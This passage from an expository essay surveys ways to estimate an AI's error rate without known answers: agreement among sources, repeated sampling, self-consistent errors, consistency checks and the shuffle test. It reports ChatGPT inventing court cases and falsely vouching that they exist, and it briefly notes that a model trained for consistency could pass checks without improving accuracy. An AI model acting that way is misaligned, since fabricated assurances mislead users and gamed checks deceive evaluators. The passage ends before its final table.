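A simplified case shows how three sources can reveal their own error rates. Suppose source 1 is right with probability $a_1$, whether the true answer is yes or no, and likewise for sources 2 and 3. Two sources agree when both are right or both are wrong, so the rate $c_{12}$ at which sources 1 and 2 agree satisfies

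$$2c_{12}-1=(2a_1-1)(2a_2-1)$$

The other two pairs give similar equations, and combining all three isolates one source:

$$(2a_1-1)^2=\frac{(2c_{12}-1)(2c_{13}-1)}{2c_{23}-1}$$

If sources 1 and 2 agree on 74% of the letters, 1 and 3 on 66%, and 2 and 3 on 62%, the right-hand side is 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24, or 0.64. Its square root is 0.8, so source 1 is right 90% of the time. The same calculation gives 80% for source 2 and 70% for source 3, so the reader can find all three error rates without knowing what any letter says.

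Even here, the reader has to assume that the sources are right more often than not. The square root could also be −0.8, and sources that were right 10%, 20% and 30% of the time would agree exactly as often.

Hui and Walter (1980), in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests*, found a way to estimate error rates with only two sources. Their method applies two medical tests to people from two populations, where the disease is more common in one than the other. Each population gives three equations, making six in total. If each test has the same error rates in both populations, there are also six unknowns: two error rates for each test and the true share of people with the disease in each population.

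Their example compared two skin tests for tuberculosis, the Mantoux and the Tine, using results for 555 people in a southern US school district and 1,322 people in a study at a Missouri sanatorium. They estimated that the Mantoux test missed 3.4% of cases and the Tine test 3.1%. In an earlier study of 362 patients whose tuberculosis had been confirmed by laboratory culture, the Mantoux missed 3.0% and the Tine 3.3%.

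Hui and Walter thought conditional independence was reasonable for tests that work in unrelated ways, such as an X-ray and a blood test. Two skin tests are less clearly unrelated, since both might miss an infected patient whose skin doesn't react. The best reason to believe Hui and Walter's figures is their close match with the laboratory cultures, which were outside information.

The reader could try the same method with two AI systems and two piles of letters, one from a trader and one from a family. The piles would differ in how often they mention a sale. But the method also requires each AI to have the same error rates on both piles, and chatbots probably wouldn't, given how much Magnus expects their accuracy to vary.

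The usual method for three or more sources comes from *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (1979), by A. P. Dawid and A. M. Skene. The method can start from provisional answers, such as the majority vote on each question, and estimate each source's error rates as if those answers were right. It then uses the error rates to give the better sources more weight, which changes some of the provisional answers, and repeats both steps until the results stop changing much.

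Researchers now apply this method to panels of AI judges. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) assumes that the judges are conditionally independent and chooses whichever of the two mirror-image solutions agrees with the majority vote. This gives the wrong solution if the majority is usually wrong. *A Jury, Not an Electorate* (2026) uses a version with one reliability figure for each AI model, and explains that these figures may differ from the models' real chances of being right.

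### Asking the same model three times

A user with only one AI might try to get the three sets of answers the formula needs by asking it each question three times. The answers can vary because chatbots usually choose their words partly at random.

Suppose the AI has a settled reading of each letter, which is right for 80% of the letters, and each answer follows that reading 95% of the time. A single answer is then right 77% of the time. But two answers about the same letter agree 90.5% of the time, so the formula gives an accuracy of 95%. That figure is how often the answers follow the AI's reading, so an error rate of 23% looks like one of 5%. More repeats would not reveal the mistake, because the answers are independent of one another once the reading is fixed, and any number of them will fit the equations perfectly with the AI's reading in place of the truth.

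Chen and colleagues therefore do not assume that repeated answers from one model are independent. In their analysis, repeats are useful only to the extent that someone has checked them against known answers.

A model's answers can be far more consistent than they are accurate. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed runs by 53 members of a graduate computer science course, who put each question to a model 50 times. On graduate-level science questions with four options, an average of 89% of the answers from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 matched its most common answer, but that answer was right only 48% of the time. A newer model would get more of these questions right, but its repeated answers would still come from a single source.

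Separate AI systems can produce the same illusion if they learned from the same text. If that text is correct for 80% of the letters and three systems each follow it 95% of the time, all three will seem 95% accurate, and so will any others that follow it as often.

Real systems share only some of their errors. For three sources as accurate and as correlated as the leading judges Hossain and colleagues tested, the formula would give an error rate of about 3% instead of 8%.

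*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured how far the Dawid–Skene method falls short. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The answer key was the majority view of 100 people on each of 1,000 pairs. The models' majority vote was right 72% of the time, whereas independent judges with the same error rates would have reached about 94%. When all nine models agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with 99.99% expected from independent judges. Across four sets of questions, neither Dawid–Skene nor a vote weighted by accuracy closed more than 11% of the gap between the majority vote and independent judges, even with access to the answer key. People often disagree about such sentences, so some of the models' errors may be defensible readings. But the models' errors were about as dependent on one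 another in a different task, where they chose the better of two responses.

The user can't measure this dependence by comparing the answers, because with three sources, finding the error rates uses all seven equations and leaves none to test whether the sources are independent. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) explains that any limit on the dependence among three judges has to come from elsewhere, such as human labels. Four sources would give fifteen equations for nine unknowns, so some kinds of dependence would show up as a poor fit. But sources that all follow the same faulty text in the way described above would still fit perfectly.

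### Learning from true statements alone

A user might have better evidence than the AI's answers, such as a large collection of statements that are certainly true. In *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025) asked whether a program could learn from such a collection to tell whether an AI ever makes false statements.

They adapted a model that E. Mark Gold introduced in 1967 to study how a learner could work out a language from examples. Their version starts with an infinite list of possible worlds, each defined by the set of statements that are true in it. One of them is the real world, but the detector isn't told which. It receives true statements one at a time, in any order, and every true statement eventually appears. It can check whether a given statement is true in a given possible world, and whether the AI would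 produce it. After each new statement, it guesses whether the AI would produce any false statements. The detector succeeds if its guesses eventually become right and stay right.

Karbasi and colleagues prove that such a detector exists only if a learner could identify the real world from the same evidence. One half of the proof is easy, because a learner who knows which world is real can check the AI's statements for one that is false in that world.

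The other half of the proof turns a detector into a learner. The learner goes through a list of possible worlds and discards any that lacks a true statement it has already seen. This test never removes worlds that contain every true statement plus some false ones. So the learner also runs the detector on each remaining world, treating the world's statements as if an AI had produced them. The detector eventually reports false statements in every world that has them, and the first world on the list that passes both tests is the real one. Detecting falsehoods is therefore as hard as learning everything that is true.

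Their example uses numbers as statements. In world *i*, the true numbers are the multiples of *i*. If the real world is world 2, the true numbers are the even ones. An AI that produces only multiples of 4 then makes no mistakes, while an AI that produces multiples of 3 does. But the even numbers the detector sees are also true in world 1, where every number is true, so 3 is not a mistake there. The detector can't rule out a world with more true statements, however many true statements it sees.

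Karbasi and colleagues mistakenly add that no detector exists for this collection, though the mistake doesn't affect the theorem. The smallest true number in world *i* is *i* itself, and it eventually appears. A detector that always guesses the world numbered by the smallest number it has seen will therefore settle on the right one.

A different collection shows the difficulty. In one possible world every number is true, and in each of the others exactly one number is false. The AI produces every number, so it makes either one false statement or none. Suppose the detector has been shown many true numbers, but not 1. If 1 never turns up, it is false, and the detector must eventually conclude that the AI has made a false statement. But 1 may turn up just after the detector reaches that conclusion. Some other number will still be missing, and the same thing can happen again. Every number may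 eventually turn up, in which case the AI made no false statements and the detector wrongly concluded infinitely many times that it had.

In 1980 Dana Angluin worked out the condition a collection must meet to avoid this problem, and few collections meet it. *Contrastive Identification and Generation in the Limit* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) restates the condition: each possible world needs a finite set of truths that don't all hold in any smaller world on the list. For the multiples of *i*, the number *i* is enough. No finite set is enough for the world in which every number is true, because any finite set leaves out a number that might be the false one.

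The result reverses if the detector also sees false statements labeled as false. Karbasi and colleagues prove that detection is then possible for every collection in their model. The detector simply checks each statement labeled false until it finds one the AI would produce. If the AI makes false statements, the detector eventually finds one, and it never flags an AI that makes none.

This is less encouraging for a user with one source than it sounds, because the labelled list eventually covers every possible statement and the detector never has to judge an unlabelled one. A reader with such a list for the Santali letter could look up the right translation without using a detector.

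The model also assumes that every statement is either true or false, that the collection of truths contains no mistakes, that the detector has unlimited computing power, and that the AI doesn't respond to prompts. Karbasi and colleagues argue that real detectors have a harder task, so these simplifications strengthen the negative result.

In other ways, though, the model's standard is stricter than a user needs. A detector has to succeed in every possible world, whatever order the true statements arrive in, and one false statement among infinitely many counts against the AI. The theorem doesn't rule out a detector that catches most of the false sentences in ordinary letters. Karbasi and colleagues leave open whether it would be easier to detect only that the share of false statements exceeds some threshold.

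### Asking the AI to vouch for itself

The easiest check is to ask the AI whether its answer is right. *Opinion and Order on Sanctions* (Castel, 2023) describes what happened when the lawyer in Magnus's example tried this. Castel was the judge in a passenger's lawsuit against the airline Avianca. The passenger's lawyers had filed a document citing court decisions that ChatGPT had invented, including *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*.

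One of the lawyers, Steven Schwartz, asked ChatGPT about the cases, and it replied that they were real and that he could find them in the legal databases Westlaw and LexisNexis. The clerk of the court that had supposedly decided *Varghese* confirmed that the ruling was not authentic.

Schwartz gave two accounts of this exchange. In May 2023 he said that ChatGPT's assurances had misled him. In June he said that he had asked only after the court raised doubts, and that the replies confirmed his suspicion that ChatGPT was answering without regard for the truth. Castel took the changing story as evidence of bad faith, and ordered two lawyers and their firm to pay $5,000. The same replies could fit both accounts. A user would expect ChatGPT to give much the same assurance about a real case, so the assurance couldn't help anyone tell a real case from an invented one.

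Schwartz had other sources that exposed ChatGPT's errors, which a user with only one source would not have. Avianca's lawyers looked for the cases and couldn't find most of them. Schwartz had also searched for *Varghese* without success, and he knew of free websites that display a decision when someone enters its citation. He told the court he had assumed ChatGPT was finding the case somewhere he couldn't.

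In philosophy, bootstrapping means using a source's own output to establish that the source is reliable. The standard example comes from Jonathan Vogel's *Reliabilism Leveled* (2000). In the philosopher Erik Wielenberg's version, Roxanne has no idea whether her car's fuel gauge is reliable. She sees that it reads "full", concludes from the reading that the tank is full, and counts the gauge as right. After ten days she has counted ten correct readings out of ten, and she concludes that the gauge is reliable.

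Roxanne would record all ten readings as correct whether the gauge was good or broken, because it is her only evidence of what is in the tank. The likelihood ratio is 1, so her record shouldn't change her odds that the gauge is reliable.

It is harder to say which step of her reasoning is wrong. Vogel used the example against reliabilism, the view that a reliable process can give people knowledge even if they have no evidence that it is reliable. On this view, Roxanne can know from a reliable gauge that her tank is full. She can also see that the gauge reads full, and the rest of her reasoning follows. Stewart Cohen argued in *Basic Knowledge and the Problem of Easy Knowledge* (2002) that the same problem affects any theory that lets a source justify beliefs before a person has reason to think the source reliable.

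Default trust is a theory of this kind. If users may believe an AI's answers without checking them, it seems that they may also count each one as correct and conclude that the AI has a perfect record. But requiring proof of reliability before trust also creates a problem, which Cohen (2010) describes for perception in *Bootstrapping, Defeasible Reasoning, and A Priori Justification*. If people may not trust their senses until they have shown them to be reliable, it is hard to see how they could ever begin to trust them.

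Jonathan Weisberg argued in 2010 that there are grounds for rejecting this type of reasoning whatever one thinks of reliabilism. In *Proper bootstrapping* (2013), Douven and Kelp reply that a blanket ban goes too far and that fairly modest restrictions are enough to block the argument against reliabilism. Whichever view is right, the gauge could not have failed Roxanne's test.

Asking an AI to check its own answer can provide some evidence of an error, because the AI sometimes says the answer was wrong. Suppose an AI is right 80% of the time, and when asked to check its answers it approves 95% of the right ones and 60% of the wrong ones. Out of 1,000 answers, it approves 760 right ones and 120 wrong ones, so an approved answer is about 86% likely to be right, only six percentage points more than before the check. It rejects 40 right answers and 80 wrong ones, so a rejection is a serious warning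 that the answer is only about 33% likely to be right.

The user can work this out only with the two approval rates, and measuring them requires answers already known to be right or wrong. The user sees only that the AI approves 88% of its answers. The equation for the letters applies here too, with the AI's accuracy in place of the true share. An approval rate of 88% also fits an AI that is right 88% of the time and checks itself perfectly. It fits an AI that is right half the time and approves 88% of its answers at random, in which case approval and rejection give no information about whether an answer is right.

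Repeating the check doesn't solve this. *Probabilistic Guarantees for Reducing Contextual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026) relies on the same two approval rates and runs each check in a new conversation so that the checks will be independent. This prevents earlier replies from influencing the check, but if the AI learned the wrong meaning of a Santali verb in training, it will use that meaning in every new conversation.

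### What could break the deadlock

Known answers are the most direct remedy, and a fairly small number can help a lot. In a simulation with three judges, *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* found that the average error of an estimate based only on their verdicts rose from 0.9 to 3.4 percentage points as the judges became more dependent on each other. When people also checked a random 10% of the items, the average error stayed below one point. Some answers become known only later, such as whether the uncle visits in May.

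Somebody else may have measured the AI's error rates already. Suppose tests show that an AI answers yes for at least a share *a* of the letters that mention a sale, and no for at least a share *b* of those that don't. If *y* is the share of yes answers, Chen and colleagues' results put the true share in the range

$$\frac{y+b-1}{b}\le\pi\le\frac{y}{a}$$

If *a* and *b* are both at least 90% and the AI answers yes for 40% of the letters, then between 33% and 44% of the letters mention a sale. Without knowing *a* and *b*, the same 40% would fit any true share. The less the test letters resemble the reader's own, the less reliable this range is.

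Another source helps if its errors have different causes, which is why the laboratory cultures helped with the skin tests. The reader has to judge whether the causes differ by looking at how the source works.

Logic also provides information that doesn't depend on the AI, since two contradictory answers can't both be true, though it may not show which one is wrong. Li and colleagues study a learner who sees only pairs of statements, exactly one of which is true in each pair. No number of these pairs can distinguish between two possible worlds that are exact opposites. In one of their examples, the pairs leave two possible worlds, and one statement known to be true is enough to decide between them.

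Finally, some answers contain what users need to check them, even if the users couldn't have produced the answers themselves. If an AI finds the factors of a large number, anyone with a calculator can multiply them to check that they give the original number. A translation from Santali gives a user who can't read the language no similar way to check it.

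## Consistency checks on the advisor's answers

A consistency check tests whether several answers from one source can all be true together. A user can often tell that two answers can't both be true without knowing whether either one is. The user supplies the rule the answers have to obey, which is the only part of the check that doesn't depend on the AI.

Suppose the reader with the pile of Santali letters asks the AI 1,000 yes-or-no questions about them, such as whether the uncle still owns the field. The reader also asks the opposite of each question in a new conversation, such as whether the uncle no longer owns it. In 80 of the 1,000 pairs, the AI answers yes to both questions or no to both. Exactly one answer in each of those pairs is wrong, so at least 80 of the 2,000 answers, or 4%, are wrong. In the other 920 pairs, the answers are consistent, so either both are right or both are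 wrong. If all of those were wrong too, 1,920 answers would be wrong, so the error rate could be anywhere from 4% to 96%.

If readers could assume that the AI's mistakes within a pair were unrelated, and that it was usually right, they could estimate its error rate rather than only a minimum. An AI that errs at random on 4.2% of its answers contradicts itself in about 8% of pairs, so its error rate is close to the minimum implied by those contradictions, 4%. But an AI that mistranslates the Santali verb for "lend" as "sell" will make the same mistake in both conversations, so its two answers will be consistent.

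### When coherence is evidence

People often believe a story because its parts fit together. The classic example of when this makes sense, given by the philosopher C. I. Lewis in 1946, is several unreliable witnesses independently telling the same detailed story.

Suppose one of the 100 fields around the uncle's village has been sold. Each villager names the right field only 10% of the time, and otherwise names one of the other 99 at random. If one villager names a field, there is a 10% chance that it is the one sold. If two villagers who haven't spoken to each other name the same field, the probability rises to 55%, and if three do, it rises to 93%. Villagers who are wrong rarely name the same field, so the best explanation of their agreement is that the field was sold.

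The example works only if the villagers are independent and each knows at least a little. Copies of one villager's story would add no evidence. If each villager named the right field only 1% of the time, which is no better than chance, the probability would stay at 1% however many agreed. Erik Olsson emphasises both conditions in *Against Coherence* (2005).

An AI's answers about one letter aren't independent. The translation may have the uncle selling a field in the first paragraph and counting the money in the third, but the AI had the first paragraph as input when it wrote the third. Language models learn to continue a text consistently with what came before, so an invented letter will usually be consistent too.

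Even with independent witnesses, a more coherent story isn't always more likely to be true. Olsson proved one version of this result, and Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann proved another in *Bayesian Epistemology* (2003). In Bovens and Hartmann's version, *n* witnesses each report one statement of a story. Let $a_i$ be the probability, before anyone reports, that exactly *i* of the statements are false. Let *x* be the chance that a witness reports a statement if it is false, divided by the chance if it is true, so that a smaller *x* means more reliable witnesses. After all the reports, the probability that the whole story is true is

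$$\frac{a_0}{a_0+a_1x+a_2x^2+\dots+a_nx^n}$$

The table applies the formula to two stories of three statements each. Both stories start with a 10% chance of being entirely true.

| Story | One false | Two false | Three false | Probability if *x* = 0.1 | Probability if *x* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 0% | 60% | 77% | 31% |
| B | 10% | 80% | 0% | 85% | 29% |

Story B is more probable than story A if the witnesses are reliable, but less probable if they are unreliable. Whichever story is judged more coherent will therefore be the less probable one at some level of reliability, so no measure based only on how well the statements fit together can rank stories by probability.

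The proof assumes that the witnesses are independent given the facts and equally reliable, and it compares stories that were equally probable at the start. Agreement still has some value under these assumptions, since the reports raised the probability of both stories well above 10%. But answers from a single AI aren't independent, so its user can't count on even that increase.

### Asking the same question again

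The simplest consistency check is to ask the same question several times, each in a new conversation. Repetition can flag particular answers that may be wrong, though it can't reveal an AI's error rate. An AI that is guessing at a rare word, for example, will often guess differently the next time.

*Self-Attention as Transport* (2026) describes an early method of this kind, SelfCheckGPT, which generates several responses to one prompt and treats differences between them as a sign of hallucination. Differences in wording can mislead, though. "He'll sell the plot" and "my uncle is going to part with the field" share few words but could translate the same sentence. In 2024 Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues published a method in *Nature* that compares meanings instead, using a quantity called semantic entropy.

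To calculate it, a program collects several answers to the same question and sorts them into groups with the same meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, which a separate language model can judge. If $p_c$ is the share of answers in group *c*, the semantic entropy is

$$H=-\sum_c p_c\ln p_c$$

Suppose the reader has the AI translate one sentence ten times. In seven translations the uncle plans to sell the field, in two he sold it last year, and in one he ploughs it. The shares are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the three terms of the sum are about 0.25, 0.32 and 0.23, which gives 0.80 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms). Ten translations with the same meaning would give 0, and ten with different meanings would give 2.30. The reader can sort the translations by hand because they are in English.

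A high value is a sign that the AI may have mistranslated the sentence. Here, at least three of the ten translations must be wrong, because the three meanings exclude one another. A value of 0 doesn't prove that the translations are correct, and it is less reassuring the more often the AI repeats its mistakes.

### Errors that repeat

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) sorted a model's wrong answers into two kinds. They took the answer the model gives when the randomness in its choice of words is turned off, then drew 15 more answers with moderate randomness. They called a wrong original answer a self-consistent error if all 15 others meant the same thing, and an inconsistent error if at least one differed in meaning.

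Among nine Qwen and Llama models of different sizes, the larger ones made far fewer inconsistent errors on trivia and school science questions, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. Asking a question again therefore reveals a smaller share of a larger model's errors.

Tan and colleagues then tested several detectors on four models. They scored each detector by AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random wrong answer as more suspect than a random right one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Semantic entropy scored between 0.82 and 0.92 on inconsistent errors, but between 0.36 and 0.54 on self-consistent ones. A score below 0.5 means the detector tended to rank right answers as more suspect than wrong ones.

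That collapse follows largely from the definition, because an error counts as self-consistent only if the answers don't vary, and a method that relies on variation can't detect it. Methods that don't rely on repetition also did worse, which is more informative. Tan and colleagues trained classifiers to recognise errors from a model's internal activity, using answers already marked as right or wrong. These classifiers scored between 0.86 and 0.96 on inconsistent errors and between 0.75 and 0.86 on self-consistent ones, so repeated errors look more like right answers even in the model's internal activity.

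Another model may not share the error. Tan and colleagues found that when Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error, the larger Llama3.1-70B consistently made the same one only 9.6% of the time. Kim and colleagues found heavy overlap between models, but they looked only at questions that both models got wrong, and those questions offered a fixed set of options. Tan and colleagues included questions that the Llama model may well have answered correctly, and had the models write their own answers. The 9.6% figure supports the earlier finding that a second model helps most when there are many ways to be wrong.

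Newer models make fewer errors, but the errors can be more repetitive. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) tested two sizes of the model Qwen3, which can answer directly or after writing out its reasoning. Each size answered 1,171 problems eight times in each mode. Althoubi calculated the chance that two wrong answers to the same problem match. Reasoning raised this chance for both sizes on all five sets of problems. For the larger model, it rose from 30% to 49% on one set of mathematics problems and from 61% to 74% on graduate-level science questions. The result held when Althoubi compared only problems that the model often got wrong in both modes, except in one comparison with too few such problems to be informative.

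Reasoning also made the models more accurate. On average across the ten comparisons, the share of problems on which fewer than half the answers were right fell from 37% to 14%. A user of a reasoning model therefore gets fewer wrong answers, but is less likely to expose the remaining errors by asking again.

*AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) reports a similar result for GPT-5 on 1,037 questions from the American law school admission test. GPT-5's first answers were wrong on about 28 questions, and taking the majority of five answers corrected 18 of them. Almost two thirds of the wrong answers were therefore unstable, which is substantial for detecting errors, although the paper treats the improvement as negligible because it is under two percentage points. On the questions that the models still missed, however, all five answers typically gave the same wrong option.

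Models repeat the same wrong answer more often on harder questions. In a small check, Ding asked the newer Claude Opus 4.7 48 graduate-level science questions, ten times each. The model gave the same answer at least eight times on 88% of the questions, and 36% of those repeated answers were wrong. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a cheaper model, was less consistent, but only 20% of its repeated answers were wrong. Some of the answer keys may be faulty, which would make both error rates too high.

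*The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) reports the same pattern in medicine. Among models with equal scores on medical tests, the more self-consistent ones were more prone to a set of known medical mistakes. Within a single model, though, consistency on a medical concept didn't predict whether the model was prone to mistakes about it. An AI's consistency is therefore not a good reason to choose it.

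Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, examined why a model's repeated answers to a question agree when they are wrong. They estimated how often a model gives each wrong answer to a question, then simulated independent draws from that distribution. For five openly available models, the simulation reproduced essentially all of the agreement. For GPT-4.1, it reproduced 81% to 93% on multiple-choice science questions and 59% to 78% on competition mathematics. Wrong answers agree mostly because each repeat is drawn from the same distribution, in which one wrong answer is more likely than the others. Agreement still helped somewhat to tell right answers from wrong ones, with AUROCs from 0.61 to 0.85.

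How well consistency checks work also depends on the subject of the question. *Rethinking Hallucinations* (2026) separates errors that persist when the prompt changes from errors that come and go. Most errors on TruthfulQA, a test built around popular misconceptions, were persistent. On Med-HALT, a medical test, far more errors were random, as if the models were guessing. In *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), semantic entropy scored only 0.58 on TruthfulQA because models had learned the misconceptions and repeated them consistently.

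### Constraints between different questions

Asking different but related questions can expose errors that repeating one question can't. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr describe a general form of such checks in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023). The user finds several inputs that are related in a known way and works out how the correct answers must be related, without needing to know those answers. If the AI's answers aren't related that way, at least one of them is wrong. For instance, Argentina can't win the World Cup without surviving the group stage, so to be consistent, an AI that gives it a 50% chance of winning must give it at least a 50% chance of surviving that stage.

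Fluri and colleagues' main example was Leela Chess Zero, a program that plays far better than any human. Nobody can say exactly how good a difficult position is, but a beginner knows that some positions must be equally good. For example, if there are no pawns and castling is impossible, rotating or mirroring the board doesn't change how good the position is. Fluri and colleagues gave Leela 200,000 such positions along with rotated and mirrored copies. Leela rates positions from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win, and for about 0.09% of these positions its ratings differed by more than 0.5. In one game between masters, Leela put Black's chance of winning at 68% and recommended a rook move, but once that move was on the board, it put the chance at 0%.

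These checks found real mistakes without a human expert. The mistakes were rare, however, and a search that deliberately evolved awkward positions found up to nine times as many large discrepancies as random sampling. A user who asks a few related questions and finds no contradiction has therefore learned little about a strong system. Leela is still an excellent source of chess advice, so a contradiction is better evidence against the particular answers than against the source.

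Language models were much less consistent when Fluri and colleagues asked them to forecast events. In 11% of pairs, GPT-4's probabilities for an event and its opposite added up to less than 80% or more than 120%. Under Bayes' rule, the chance of one event times the chance of a second event given the first must be the same whichever event is taken first. GPT-4's two results differed by more than 4 percentage points in 59% of cases. When the researchers had GPT-4 consider each question together with its opposite, the share of pairs with totals that far from 100% fell from 11% to 3%. But its answers to rephrased questions became slightly less consistent, so doing better on one check didn't mean that its forecasts were more coherent overall.

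Forecasts can also be used to test whether consistent answers are more accurate, because they eventually come true or don't. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) tested a range of forecasting systems against ten rules of probability in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*. They measured each violation by the profit a gambler could make from it. If an AI gives each of two rival parties a 60% chance of winning an election, a gambler can sell it a ticket on each party for 60 cents that pays $1 if that party wins. The gambler collects $1.20 and pays out at most $1.

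Paleka and colleagues compared these violations with the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between a forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Systems with fewer violations generally had better scores, but the correlation depended on the rule. For a rule about conditional probabilities, it was 0.92 on questions from prediction markets and 0.71 on questions from news articles. For the rule that the probabilities of an event and its opposite must add up to 100%, it was 0.60 on the market questions and −0.36 on the news questions, where more consistent systems tended to do worse. Some of the correlation arises because better models are both more consistent and more accurate. It also compares whole systems, so a user can't use it to decide which individual forecast to doubt.

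Making a forecaster consistent doesn't make it accurate. Paleka and colleagues built a version of GPT-4o-mini that adjusted its own forecasts until a gambler could no longer profit from inconsistencies among them. It became more consistent on the rules used for the adjustment, but not reliably on other rules, and its forecasts didn't reliably become more accurate. They point out that a forecaster that answers 50% to everything passes several of the checks while providing no information.

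Stronger forecasters have the same problem. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5.1 with access to news searches. When the model forecast both an event and its opposite, the two probabilities still added up to a total that was typically about 22 percentage points off from 100%. The researchers tried several ways to remove the contradictions.

| Method | Contradictions removed | Change in Brier score (lower is better) |
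|---|---|---|
| Smallest adjustment that makes the forecasts consistent | All | −2.8% |
| Asking a language model to reconcile them | All | +4.0% |
| Averaging ten forecasts for each question | About half | −6.6% |
| Training a model to reconcile them from the forecaster's reasoning | 83% to 90% | −9.3% |

Asking a language model to reconcile the forecasts removed every contradiction but made the forecasts less accurate. Averaging left about half the contradictions, yet improved accuracy more than the smallest adjustment did. The most accurate method was to train a model on past questions with known outcomes, information that a user with only one source doesn't have. When the forecaster's reasoning was unavailable, the improvement fell from 9.3% to 2.7%.

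Other tests have found much better consistency. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) reports excellent scores for most models on checks such as whether they give bitcoin at least as high a probability of passing $200,000 as of passing $220,000. These price levels were outcomes of a single event, whereas Yuan and colleagues' system forecast each question separately. An AI that sees related questions together can make its answers consistent even if they are wrong, so a user is more likely to expose contradictions by asking each question in a new conversation, with memory of earlier chats turned off.

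Developers can also train models to be consistent. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) reviews several studies in which training reduced violations of the rules of probability. In one, researchers trained a model on how events turned out, so the training also pushed it toward accuracy. If developers reward consistency itself, a model can learn to pass the checks without getting any more answers right, and passing them then becomes weaker evidence of accuracy.

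### Changing the input

Programmers faced a version of this problem long before language models, because nobody can independently work out the correct output of some programs. In 1998 T. Y. Chen, S. C. Cheung and S. M. Yiu proposed metamorphic testing, in which the tester changes the input in a way that should have a predictable effect on the output. For example, a tester who doesn't know the sine of 1.234 can still check that a program gives the same result for the sine of π − 1.234. If the two results clearly differ, the program has a bug. A program that returns 0 for every input would pass this test, just as a forecaster that always answers 50% passes some of Paleka and colleagues' checks.

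Fluri and colleagues describe their checks as a form of metamorphic testing, which can be useful when people disagree about the right answer. In one experiment, they had GPT-3.5 decide whether to grant bail to 1,560 suspects, then changed the suspects' criminal records. In 78 cases, the model refused bail to a suspect but granted it when the record was worse. Nobody would defend both decisions, even if lawyers could argue over whether the suspect should get bail.

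A reader who knows no Santali can still delete a sentence from the letter, swap two paragraphs, or replace the uncle's name with another name copied from elsewhere in the letter, then ask for a new translation. If the AI is really translating, the English should change in the same place and stay much the same everywhere else. If deleting a line about the weather makes the AI describe a wedding instead of the sale of a field, it was probably inventing the translation.

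The rules for translation are looser than those for sines or chessboards. Deleting a sentence from the letter may rightly change "he" to "my uncle" in the translation of the next one. Fluri and colleagues mostly used rules with no exceptions, so that every violation was a real error, and accepted missing other errors. A reader who uses looser rules will catch more errors but also raise false alarms. Neither approach will catch a verb that the AI misreads the same way in every version of the letter.

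A user can test answers to multiple-choice questions by reordering the options. Ding did this with 48 science questions and found that GPT-4.1-mini's most common answer had the same content in every order on only 35% of them. Some of the model's apparent certainty came from a preference for certain positions. Repeating the questions without reordering the options would not have revealed this.

Back-translation is a popular check for people who can't read one of the languages. The user has the AI translate a text into the other language and back again, then compares the result with the original. Someone writing to the uncle in English could do this before sending the letter. But if the letter offers him a field, and the AI wrongly takes the Santali word for "boat" to mean "field", the Santali letter will offer him a boat. The AI will then translate that word back as "field", so the English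 will come back unchanged. If the English comes back garbled, the mistake may have happened in the translation back, and the Santali may be fine.

The check is trickier for someone who has received a letter in Santali. If the reader has the English translation put into Santali and back into English, the AI works only from its own English text, so even a completely invented translation could pass perfectly. A better check is to stop at the Santali version and compare it with the letter sign by sign, which doesn't require knowing what the signs mean. In a new conversation, the AI has only the English to work from, so it could hardly reproduce long stretches of the letter unless the English contained much of their meaning. A close match is therefore good evidence that the AI didn't invent the translation, though some words could still be swapped. A poor match is much weaker evidence that the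 translation is wrong, because most sentences have several good translations.

### The shuffle test

*On Non-Interactive Evaluation of Animal Communication Translators* (Paradise, Gruber and Kalai, 2025) presents a consistency check for an extreme case of having only one source. If somebody built an AI that translated whale sounds into English, no person could say whether the translations were right. The check is to translate each turn of a conversation separately, then see whether the translations make more sense in their original order than in a shuffled one.

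To illustrate the problem, the researchers had three OpenAI models translate a Wikipedia article in Santali as a whole. GPT-3.5 produced an essay on indigenous children and wild animals, GPT-4 an account of the Sarna religion, and GPT-5 a history of a railway line in the city of Patna, which is the article's actual subject. All three translations are in understandable English, and a reader who knows no Santali couldn't tell from any one of them whether it matched the article.

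The difference became obvious when the same models translated the article one paragraph at a time. GPT-3.5's six paragraphs were about forest fires, a Santal uprising, injustice in the world, systems of government, a thirsty crow and a man who lied to a tiger. GPT-4 moved from a famine to missing people to the history of dreams. GPT-5 wrote about the railway in all six. A model that is inventing content can stay consistent only if it has access to what it has already written.

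To turn this into a score, Paradise and colleagues show a judge the translated paragraphs in their original order and in a random order, and ask which version is more natural. They repeat this with ten random orders and present each pair both ways round in case the judge favours whichever version comes first. The score is the share of comparisons in which the judge chooses the original order. Invented paragraphs should score about 0.5, because their content doesn't depend on their position in the original.

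Using GPT-5 as the judge still meant relying on an AI, but only for its knowledge of how a sensible English text is organised, which the researchers could test separately. They gave it paragraphs from English Wikipedia, whose original order they knew, and it picked that order 96% of the time, compared with 61% for GPT-3.5.

They then compared the test with ordinary grading. Fifteen models translated 100 Wikipedia articles, ten in each of ten languages with little training text, including Santali. GPT-4 graded the translations against the English versions of the articles. The researchers also had GPT-5 invent ten languages for imaginary aliens. They gave 13 of the models a full description of each language and repeated the experiment sentence by sentence. The table shows the correlation between the shuffle scores and the grades, where 1 is perfect.

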